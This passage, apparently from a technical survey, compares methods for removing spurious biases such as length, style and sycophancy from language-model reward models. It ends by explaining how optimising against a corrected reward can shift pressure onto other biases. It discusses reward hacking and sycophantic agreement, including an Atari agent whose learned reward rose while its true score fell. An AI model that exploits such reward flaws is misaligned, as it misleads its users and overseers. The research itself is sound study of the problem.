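The researchers then projected out the direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen 8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Its rate of accepting correct suggestions, on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama on maths questions, acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while acceptance of wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction seems to represent agreement with the user both when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

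A separate experiment supports this explanation. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the reward model's final features to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. Given one example of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly with a probability between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 when telling long answers from short ones.

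If no linear function of the features can separate the two kinds of agreement, refitting the head on balanced pairs would also fail. But the classifier has to work across different questions, while a reward head compares two answers to the same question, so much of the variation cancels. A refit might therefore do somewhat better than this test suggests.

Model style is the other resistant bias on their list. For each response, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with its reward. The correlations had an average magnitude of about 0.1. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text that was typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The test did not hold quality fixed, so text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply have been better.

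The evidence that style is hard to correct linearly is also weaker. A linear classifier could partly detect style, with scores between 0.66 and 0.85, and removing one direction lowered those scores to between 0.53 and 0.62. Scores for length fell to between 0.51 and 0.77 in the same test. On this measure, one direction captured style about as well as it captured length, although the style signal was weaker initially.

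### Flawed answers of the same length

Projection needs examples that isolate a bias someone has already named, whereas *HARVE* estimates its directions from a reward model's own mistakes. Liu, Bo and colleagues built a test set for it, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of a sound response and a flawed one. For 784 of these, a language model added one flaw to a sound answer about law or compliance while keeping its length and structure. For example, it invented a court case, left out part of a legal test or removed a necessary caveat. Law students supervised by attorneys reviewed the pairs. The flawed versions were on average 1% longer, so a reward model can't identify the sound response by its length.

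Eight reward models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Some of the worst failures were on pairs where caveats had been removed from one response. One three-billion-parameter model preferred the properly qualified answer in only 21% of those pairs, which fits the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found.

The edit to the head has four steps:

1. Choose the three or four legal flaws on which the reward model does worst in the 157 training pairs.
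2. For each flaw $k$, take the pairs in which the flawed response scored higher. Average the feature differences $h^{\text{flawed}} - h^{\text{sound}}$ and scale the result to length one, which gives the direction $v_k$.
3. Build the matrix $P$ that projects onto the space spanned by these directions. They can overlap, so the method first computes perpendicular directions that span the same space.
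4. Replace the head $w$ with $w - \alpha P w$, and choose the strength $\alpha$ on 79 further pairs.

Step 2 guarantees that the head has a positive weight along each $v_k$, because $w \cdot (h^{\text{flawed}} - h^{\text{sound}})$ is positive in every selected pair. Without this selection, the average direction had a cosine of −0.05 with the head, so subtracting it could have weakened a correct judgement. However, the selection left an average of only nine pairs for estimating each direction, and only three in several cases, in feature spaces with 1,024 to 6,144 dimensions.

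The table gives averages over the eight reward models. The fine-tuned versions used the same 157 pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary preference pairs.

| Test pairs | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The gain on targeted flaws is 24 points by this calculation. The text of *HARVE* gives 21.1, which does not match its per-model results. Either gain is large for an edit based on a few dozen pairs, and shows that the frozen features contained usable information about these flaws. Accuracy on the other flaws fell in three of the eight models. RM-Mistral alone accounts for about half of the average gain on RM-Bench.

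The comparison with fine-tuning has limited value because fine-tuning ran for only about 180 small updates and adapted the layers below the head while leaving the head frozen. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not compare the edit with a logistic regression that refits the head on the same pairs, which would have tested last-layer retraining directly.

The chosen $\alpha$ was also above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50, which reverses the effect of the flaw directions instead of only removing it. At 2.50 the head's component in these directions is $-1.5$ times its original value, so the new head penalises these features more strongly than the old one rewarded them. This reversal doesn't lower test scores, because the features always belong to the flawed response. A head that penalises confident wording might do worse on a legal question with a definite answer, where caveats would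 be out of place.

Liu, Bo and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared with general presentation and a remainder. Removing only the presentation part lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the features interact, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Accuracy changes only when a score gap changes sign, so two edits that each shrink a gap without reversing it can reverse it together.

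### Choosing an edit without preference labels

*BIASREDUCER* prepares edits for seven attributes (length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use), then selects which edits to use for a new dataset. Liu, Miao and colleagues first train an encoder on feature differences from a public preference dataset, with one output $z_a$ for each attribute $a$. They use word counts and similar measurements to train each output to track its attribute, and controlled rewrites, such as a longer version of the same response, to set which direction counts as "more".

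The direction of each edit is the covariance between the features and this output, $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$. The edited head is

$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from $\epsilon$, this is the usual projection formula with $C_a$ as the direction. The choice of direction has a simple consequence. The covariance between the edited score and the attribute is

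$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\, z_a) = w_a \cdot C_a \approx (1 - \lambda)\, w \cdot C_a$$

so at $\lambda = 1$ the score no longer correlates with the attribute on the data that supplied $C_a$. The encoder's own dictionary directions have no such property, and edits along them raised accuracy by only about half a point.

Making the reward uncorrelated with length differs from making it ignore length when quality is fixed, and it can reduce the weight on quality. In the first constructed example, the better response was the longer one in 74% of pairs, and ordinary training gave weights of 1.39 on quality and 2.20 on length. If $z_a$ measures length perfectly, $C_a$ points along $(0.48, 1)$, because the correlation between quality and length is 0.48. With $\lambda = 1$, the edited weights are 0.27 and −0.13, so the edit removes four-fifths of the weight on quality and introduces a small penalty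 on length. Projecting out $(0, 1)$ instead would have left weights of 1.39 and 0.

Liu, Miao and colleagues limit this kind of damage by choosing, for each attribute, the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. In the constructed example, $\lambda = 1$ lowers that accuracy from 90% to 80%, so any limit below ten points would rule it out. The method therefore uses preference labels, but only to choose $\lambda$.

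For a new dataset it needs only responses and their original scores. It ranks the attributes by two quantities:

$$G_a = \left|\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot h,\, z_a)\right|, \qquad I_a = \mathbb{E}\,\left|w_a \cdot h - w \cdot h\right|$$

The first measures how strongly the reward varies with the attribute on the new data, and the second measures how much the prepared edit would change the scores. The method adds the two ranks and applies the edit with the lowest sum, or combines several edits. A sample of 100 responses per subset led to the same choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

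The table gives accuracy averaged over five reward models. One fine-tuning baseline follows RRM, and the other uses responses rewritten to change one attribute. Arena-StyleConflict is the set of 1,000 human votes for a shorter response over a longer one, and JudgeBiasBench is another test of bias in automatic judges.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rewrites | One edit | Several edits |
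|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

Combining edits raised the averages by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than either kind of fine-tuning did, although RRM fine-tuning was better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models. Choosing an edit for each dataset helped most on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, reusing the edit that had done best on the original preference data gained 6.6 points, slightly more than the 6.2 gained by choosing a single edit for that dataset.

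The selection rule finds attributes that influence the reward, but without labels it cannot distinguish harmful influence from legitimate influence. If a new dataset consists of questions that need thorough answers, and the reward model rightly scores longer answers higher, $G_a$ for length will be large and the method will tend to choose the length edit, as it would on a dataset full of padded answers. The benchmarks here were collections of known bias failures, where weakening a strong influence was likely to help.

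### Accuracy on aligned and conflicting pairs

A correction that lowers the reward for length should help on conflicting pairs and may hurt on aligned ones, so a test needs both kinds of pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results on each kind separately for five features of style. The paper's own method leaves the head unchanged. It finds neurons whose activity correlates with a feature such as length or the number of exclamation marks, and sets them to their median values whenever the reward model scores a response. It changes less than 2% of all neurons, mostly in early layers.

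They compared it with two corrections of the final score: a fixed penalty per character and the length calibration that Fein and colleagues also tested. The table gives results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. The first two columns divide RewardBench pairs by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one.

| Correction | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, all |
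|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues say the advantage of fixing neurons is that it avoids a trade-off. In FsfairX, fixing neurons did so mainly by changing very little, since accuracy on conflicting pairs rose by only 0.1 points. The two length corrections did much better on RewardBench in worst-group accuracy, gaining seven to eight points while losing 1.7 points on aligned pairs. The result depends on the reward model. GRM, a two-billion-parameter model, began with almost equal accuracy on the two groups, and the length calibration lowered its accuracy on conflicting pairs by a point.

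The RM-Bench columns matter for interpreting the results for *HARVE* and *BIASREDUCER* because difficulty in RM-Bench depends on style: the more elaborately presented response is the preferred one in easy pairs and the rejected one in hard pairs. The easy and hard sets are therefore close to an aligned and a conflicting group. Length calibration replaced FsfairX's bias towards elaborate answers with one against them, so its accuracy rose by 30 points on hard pairs and fell by 29 on easy pairs, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

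*HARVE* raised the same model's accuracy on hard pairs by about four points, and *BIASREDUCER* raised other models' accuracy on hard pairs by an average of 8.3 points. However, a gain on hard pairs alone could come from better judgement of quality or from a partial reversal of the bias. The plain length penalty also gained 9.7 points on these pairs.

Arena-StyleConflict has the same weakness to a greater degree, because every pair in it is conflicting. A head that always scored the shorter response higher would get 100%, and one that scored responses at random would get 50%, almost exactly the edited heads' average. Random scoring would have gained about 17 points on average, compared with 18 from the edits. The limit on lost accuracy in ordinary preference data makes it unlikely that the edits simply added noise, and some heads did better than chance, including one at 69.6%. But the average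 gain shows that the edited heads favor long answers less, not necessarily that they are better at identifying the answer people prefer.

Even separate scores for both groups apply only to the features and pairs in the test. Shinoda and colleagues included an uncorrected reward model with 70 billion parameters. It scored 96.7% on RewardBench pairs where the chosen response was longer and 95.7% where it was shorter, so by that measure it had almost no length bias. On RM-Bench, where responses also differ in formatting and detail, it scored 92.8% on the easy pairs and 52.4% on the hard ones.

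## Group-robust training of the whole preference model

Refitting a head can only reweight features that the backbone already computes. Other researchers agree that spurious features in preference data receive too much weight, but they train the backbone along with the head. Their methods mostly adapt ideas from work on classifiers, such as minimising the worst group's loss, balancing the data or penalising dependence on the spurious feature.

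Some of these methods use models without a separate reward head. A *pairwise model* reads a prompt with both responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy itself on preference pairs. Inverting the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward for which a policy $\pi$ would be optimal:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

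The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss.

### The worst group of annotators

Group DRO for classifiers minimises the loss of the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to DPO:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ contains the comparisons from one population of annotators, such as the people of one country. The developer must know which population each comparison came from, but needs no information about spurious features.

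This choice of groups protects a minority whose tastes differ from the majority's, but it does not correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose two populations chose as in the first constructed example, where the chosen response was better in 80% of pairs and longer in 90%. Each population's loss is lowest at the same weights, so the worst-group objective gives the same result as ordinary training, 1.39 on quality and 2.20 on length.

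A developer could instead use aligned and conflicting pairs as the groups. In the first example, this removes the length weight, as balancing does. In the second example, where the chosen response was better in 70% of aligned pairs and 90% of conflicting ones, balancing left a length weight of 0.42, and the worst-group objective leaves about 0.49. The length weight is higher because quality explains the choices less well in aligned pairs, so their loss is higher after balancing and the objective gives them slightly more than half the total weight. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore does not guarantee that the model will ignore length.

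### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* balances the data without measuring any spurious feature. Its starting point is that length, bold type or a stock opening phrase is visible in a response whatever the prompt, while a response is good only in relation to its prompt. For each prompt, the method borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples. The prompt then has six responses, which form 15 pairs:

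- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed. The response that belongs to the prompt wins.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

A long, heavily formatted response that won on its own prompt now loses on other prompts. Across the eight mixed pairs, the winners are not longer on average than the losers, so length does not predict the label.

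Many of the added pairs are so easy that a model learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary pairwise model on 700,000 pairs, ran it on half of the added pairs, and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original data, these made up 2.4 million pairs for training the final model.

With Gemma-2-9B as the backbone, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers then used the old and new preference models to label data for separate DPO policies. After a statistical adjustment for response length, the win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% for the old policy and 52.5% for the new one. Without the adjustment, it rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but the new policy's responses were much shorter,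 averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416.

The ties contributed little. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher (8.44 instead of 8.31). One possible reason is that the mixed pairs had already balanced the data. Another is that a network can learn to score all off-topic responses alike while still favouring length among responses that fit the prompt.

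The method also can't balance a bias that depends on the prompt, such as sycophancy. A response borrowed from another prompt rarely agrees or disagrees with an opinion in the new prompt, so the added pairs contain almost no examples of sycophancy.

### Rewriting answers to add a bias

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much reward models and people differ on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten by the model. The researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

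The four reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. The rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

The preferences in the training data were weaker. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. Annotators chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response used it, and the response with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one had a list.

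Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. They may be right, but the test doesn't show how much weight a model puts on jargon, because when two responses differ in almost nothing else, even a tiny positive weight determines which one scores higher.

To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people to 32.5%, with little change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

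The results were mixed because the new pairs always add the feature to the rejected response. This makes every new pair a conflicting pair, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. The penalty helped with jargon and vagueness, which the models had overvalued. But the models already chose agreeable answers less often than people did, and lists about as often as people did, so for these features the penalty moved them further from human judgement.

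### Rewriting answers to change their quality

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start instead from core features, the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify these features and then to improve or worsen an answer in one of them. The rewrite and the original form a new preference pair.

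A rewrite that makes an explanation clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which does not require the developer to identify length as a problem. The clearer answer should win on the original question, but neither answer is useful on the unrelated one, so the longer one should not score higher there.

Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and ordinary models on the same preference dataset, with Gemma-2-9B as the backbone. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

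| Training | Pairwise model | Bradley–Terry reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| *RRM* | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

In the pairwise comparison, Crome's largest gains over *RRM* were in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Crome's rewrites, and a deliberately damaged version of a correct solution carries information about correctness, whereas *RRM* only rearranges existing responses. Some of Crome's advantage may therefore come from new information about quality rather than from less reliance on style.

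Results on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench pairs in ways meant to preserve their meaning, support this reading. In a version of the experiment where the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the new answers, Crome scored 67.9% on reWordBench, *RRM* 64.7% and the ordinary model 60.0%. Crome's score was 17.3 points lower than on RewardBench, *RRM*'s 17.9 and the ordinary model's 20.6. Crome was more accurate than *RRM* on both benchmarks, but its accuracy fell almost as much.

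The ties mattered more here than in *RRM*. Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds, including paraphrases and rewrites that raise a worse answer to the quality of a better one. Adding each kind to the preference pairs raised average accuracy. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and the equal-quality rewrites worked best on reWordBench.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no winner, so training averages the Bradley–Terry loss over both possible labels. For a score gap $m$ between the two responses, the loss and its slope are

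$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

Moya and colleagues build on their earlier finding that ties counter both causes of spurious reliance that persist with unlimited data: an average advantage for the chosen response, and leakage. The responses in a perfect tie differ only in spurious features, so those features have no difference in quality to correlate with, which prevents leakage. Giving each response an equal chance of being labelled the winner removes the average advantage. Adding ties therefore changes the data distribution.

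Ties produce a much larger gradient on the length weight when the two responses differ more in length. The reward head from the second constructed example has a length weight of 0.42. If two equally good responses differ by one unit of length, the score gap is 0.42 and the gradient on the length weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(0.21) \times 1 \approx 0.10$. If they differ by four units, the gap is 1.68 and the gradient is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(0.84) \times 4 \approx 1.37$, about 13 times as large.

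For a policy that is log-linear in fixed features, Moya and colleagues work out how much adding a small amount of tie $j$ would reduce spurious reliance:

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N} \tanh\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right) \left\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \right\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs, and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features between the tied responses. $E$ measures reliance on spurious features as their average squared contribution to the score gap, and $\nabla_s E$ is its gradient with respect to the spurious weights. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the preference data constrain these weights after the core weights have adjusted.

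The last factor can make $A_j$ negative, in which case training on the tie increases reliance. Suppose a model favours both length and emojis, and the longer of two tied responses has fewer emojis but scores higher. Training on the tie then lowers the weight on length but raises the weight on emojis.

Computing $A_j$ requires second derivatives and a list of the spurious features, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper rule. They assume that the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed, with the same covariance as in the preference data apart from scale. The expected value of $A_j$ is then proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$, which grows with the absolute size of the score gap. Their method, Selective Tie Learning, can therefore work as follows:

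1. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs.
2. Score both responses in every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest score gaps, up to a chosen number.
4. Train a new model on the preference pairs and the selected ties.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model with DPO. In one task, the model had to choose the better of two hotels. The right answer depended on price, distance, star rating and a random component. Seven other details, such as the building's age, predicted the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. Accuracy was 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the largest score gaps. In the other task, safe responses usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with ties selected by score gap.

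The researchers planted the spurious features themselves, so they could create nearly perfect ties. With real data, selecting pairs with large score gaps could make the model worse. If a rewrite accidentally ruins an answer, a good reward model will score the two versions very differently, so the method would keep this false tie and train the model to score the good and ruined answers equally.

### Penalties for measured shortcuts

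Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM, unrelated to the preference dataset and the image method of the same name. It needs a numerical score $\Phi_j$ for every shortcut $j$. Simple formulas measure length and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. For one batch of data, the loss is

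$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\Delta r_i - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. $K_i$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut scores, and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it asks for a larger score gap between responses that no shortcut can tell apart. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a shortcut score across the batch.

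The first change is small because Ye and colleagues keep $\lambda_1$ at or below 0.1, which increases a pair's influence on training by at most about 11% (a factor of $e^{0.1}$). The correlation penalty therefore probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama backbone, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method of the same size and 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for a Skywork reward model of the same size. Some of the competing models were trained on different data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new loss.

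Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet its accuracy fell from 90.6% on the easy pairs, where the preferred response has the more elaborate style, to 46.9% on the hard pairs, where the rejected response does. The Skywork model scored 89.0% and 46.6%, so by this test PRISM depended on style about as much.

Both findings can be true, because a correlation pooled over prompts can be close to zero even if the reward model favours elaborate responses within each prompt. As in *BIASREDUCER*, removing the overall correlation can also reduce the weight the reward model gives to quality.

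### Separating the bias from the representation

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the spurious information before fitting the reward. They assume that a few hidden variables generate each text. Some depend on a measured spurious attribute $S$, such as length, and the rest, $Z_C$, are independent of it. They prove that a model reproducing the joint distribution of texts and $S$ can recover $Z_C$, up to an invertible transformation, if $S$ affects the other hidden variables strongly enough.

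The guarantee covers only what is independent of $S$. If $S$ is length and better answers tend to be longer, quality is not independent of $S$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The practical method, CARD, has two stages. The first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few variables and then reconstructs it. It builds on two older language models, using BERT to compress and GPT-2 to reconstruct. A penalty discourages dependence between $Z_C$ and $S$. The second stage trains a small network to compute a reward from the recovered $Z_C$ alone.

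Ng and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy using questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. In the training data, they usually put the phrase "Yes, you are right" before correct answers, and sometimes before incorrect ones. They then varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test sets. The second column comes from a similar experiment with shoe reviews, where positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

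| Reward model | Injected sycophancy | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on BERT features | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| The same with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the sycophancy questions, CARD stayed within 0.05 of the accuracy of a reward model trained without the injected phrase, so its remaining errors probably come mostly from the difficulty of judging the answers rather than from the phrase.

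On the shoe reviews, most of the improvement in lowest accuracy from 0.31 to 0.60 seems to come from the autoencoder's representation as a whole rather than from discarding the spurious variables. When Ng and colleagues trained the reward on all the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, the lowest accuracy was still 0.55. Discarding the spurious variables had a clearer effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

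A second theorem doesn't require $S$ and relies instead on differences between annotators. It assumes that the reward is linear in the hidden variables, that every annotator values every core feature, and that no spurious feature influences every annotator. The text experiments don't test this version. Like the worst-group objective over populations, it can't detect a bias that all annotators share.

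### What the methods require

Compared with a head refit, most of these methods need less of one kind of information but more computation.

| Method | What the developer must know in advance | Main costs beyond a head refit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss over annotators | The population behind each comparison | Training the policy while tracking each population's loss |
| *RRM* | No list of biases, but they must be visible without the prompt | A first model to filter the data, then a second training run on over three times as many pairs |
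| Rewrites that add a bias (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Each bias, how to detect it, and whether the model overvalues it | Rewriting by GPT-4o and fine-tuning |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | The core qualities, which a language model can list | Several kinds of rewriting, a first model to filter the data, and a second training run |
| Selective Tie Learning (Moya and colleagues) | A rewrite that changes the bias but not the quality | Scoring the candidate ties and training twice |
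| PRISM (Ye and colleagues) | Each shortcut and a way to score it | GPT-4o ratings of training responses and a full training run |
| CARD (Ng and colleagues) | A measurement of the spurious attribute | Training an autoencoder before the reward |

### Does the backbone need to change?

The main experiments in these studies compare corrected training with ordinary training, so they show whether new data or a new loss helps, but not which layers had to change. A direct test would freeze the ordinary model's backbone and fit a new head to the same corrected data.

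Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers and found that group DRO lost most of its advantage once the ordinary networks had a new last layer. In *BIASREDUCER*, editing the heads produced larger average gains than *RRM*-style fine-tuning. The theory of tie training assumes fixed features, so it applies directly to a reward head on a frozen backbone.

CARD is not clear evidence for retraining the backbone either. Its second stage trains a small network on a frozen representation, which is much like refitting a non-linear head. The comparison with BERT features suggests that a better representation can help, but BERT is far smaller and older than the backbones of current reward models, which may already separate these features.

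Changing the backbone is easier to justify when the backbone lacks a core feature, such as one that separates sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Crome's improvement in reasoning may be an example, but confirming this would require refitting only the head on the same rewritten answers.

Sycophancy is another candidate for whole-model training. Fein and colleagues found that a linear classifier had trouble distinguishing agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one, so a new linear head might fail too. Retraining more of the network could in principle make the two easier to separate, but there is little evidence yet that it does. Fine-tuning by Bharadwaj and colleagues moved reward models further from human judgements of agreeable answers, and CARD succeeded on a fixed phrase, which is much easier to detect than a response that defers to a user's mistake.

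## Why tests on fixed responses cannot certify the effect on a policy

Most of the evidence on corrected reward models comes from tests on previously collected responses. These tests can show that a reward model no longer prefers the longer response in the pairs tested, but they can't show what a language model will write after being optimised against the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that larger or more varied sets of fixed responses would not solve this problem in general. They are concerned with *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias of a reward moves optimisation pressure onto another.

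### Audit data and policy outputs

Developers test a reward model on the *audit distribution*, a fixed set of prompts and responses, and often fit a correction to the same data. The responses of a policy optimised for the reward form the *policy-induced distribution*. Correcting the reward changes the optimal policy, so the original and corrected rewards lead to different policy-induced distributions.

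*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this problem in an Atari game. Researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score plummeted. For language models, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that optimisation gives most weight to regions that the training data may barely cover, so it judges a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy instead of by the model's prediction error. Lamparth and colleagues ask, more narrowly, which measurements can show that editing a reward to remove a known bias helped.

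### Removing a feature on the audit data

Let $\Phi(x,y)$ be a list of numerical features of a response, such as its length, its quality and how confident it sounds. The *linear reliance* of a reward $\tilde r$ on these features is the set of coefficients in its best linear approximation on the audit data:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\,\tilde r]$$

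This is a multiple regression of the score on the features, without an intercept. A *single-feature correction* is any change to the reward that brings one chosen coefficient closer to zero on the audit data. The standard version subtracts the feature's fitted contribution:

$$\tilde r'(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the coefficient on length is 2.20, the correction takes 2.20 off the score for every unit of length. Repeating the regression on the same audit data then gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves all the others unchanged. This follows from the algebra of regression, so a developer learns nothing from finding that the targeted bias is gone from that data.

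A coefficient that is zero on the audit responses need not be zero on other data. Suppose a reward contains the square of length, measured in standard deviations from the audit average, and the audit lengths follow a normal distribution. The score rises with length among responses longer than average and falls among shorter ones, so the best-fitting straight line is flat and the linear reliance is zero. If an optimised policy's responses are one standard deviation longer on average, with the same spread, the same reward's linear reliance on length is 2.

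This change requires a reward that is not linear in the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues show that an exactly linear reward has the same coefficients on every distribution, so a coefficient corrected to zero stays at zero. Optimisation can still change the policy's average length, because features occur together. If the starting model's confident responses tend to be short, rewarding confidence will also shorten responses. Lamparth and colleagues therefore judge a correction by the average of each feature in the policy's responses, not by the coefficients.

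### Best-of-16 with three features

In the first constructed example, the reward head had weights of 1.39 on quality and 2.20 on length. We add a third feature, confidence, with an invented weight of 0.85. We assume that among the starting model's responses to a prompt, the three features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution.

The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The winner in best-of-16 therefore scores about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected value on feature $j$ is

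$$1.77 \times \frac{w_j}{\sqrt{w_q^2 + w_l^2 + w_c^2}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the score. Setting the length weight to zero reduces it from 2.74 to 1.63. The table compares best-of-16 with the optimal policy under a fixed KL penalty, which shifts each independent feature by $w_j/\beta$. With $\beta = 1.55$, the two methods give the same averages before the correction.

| Feature | Best-of-16, before | Best-of-16, after | Fixed KL penalty, before | Fixed KL penalty, after |
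|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.90 | 1.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Length | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In best-of-16, the squares of the average shifts in quality, length and confidence always add up to about 3.1, which is 1.77 squared. When the correction stops selection from acting on length, selection therefore acts more strongly on quality and confidence. The expected quality gain rises from 0.90 to 1.51, as intended, but the confidence drift also rises from 0.55 to 0.92, even though the weight on confidence stays at 0.85.

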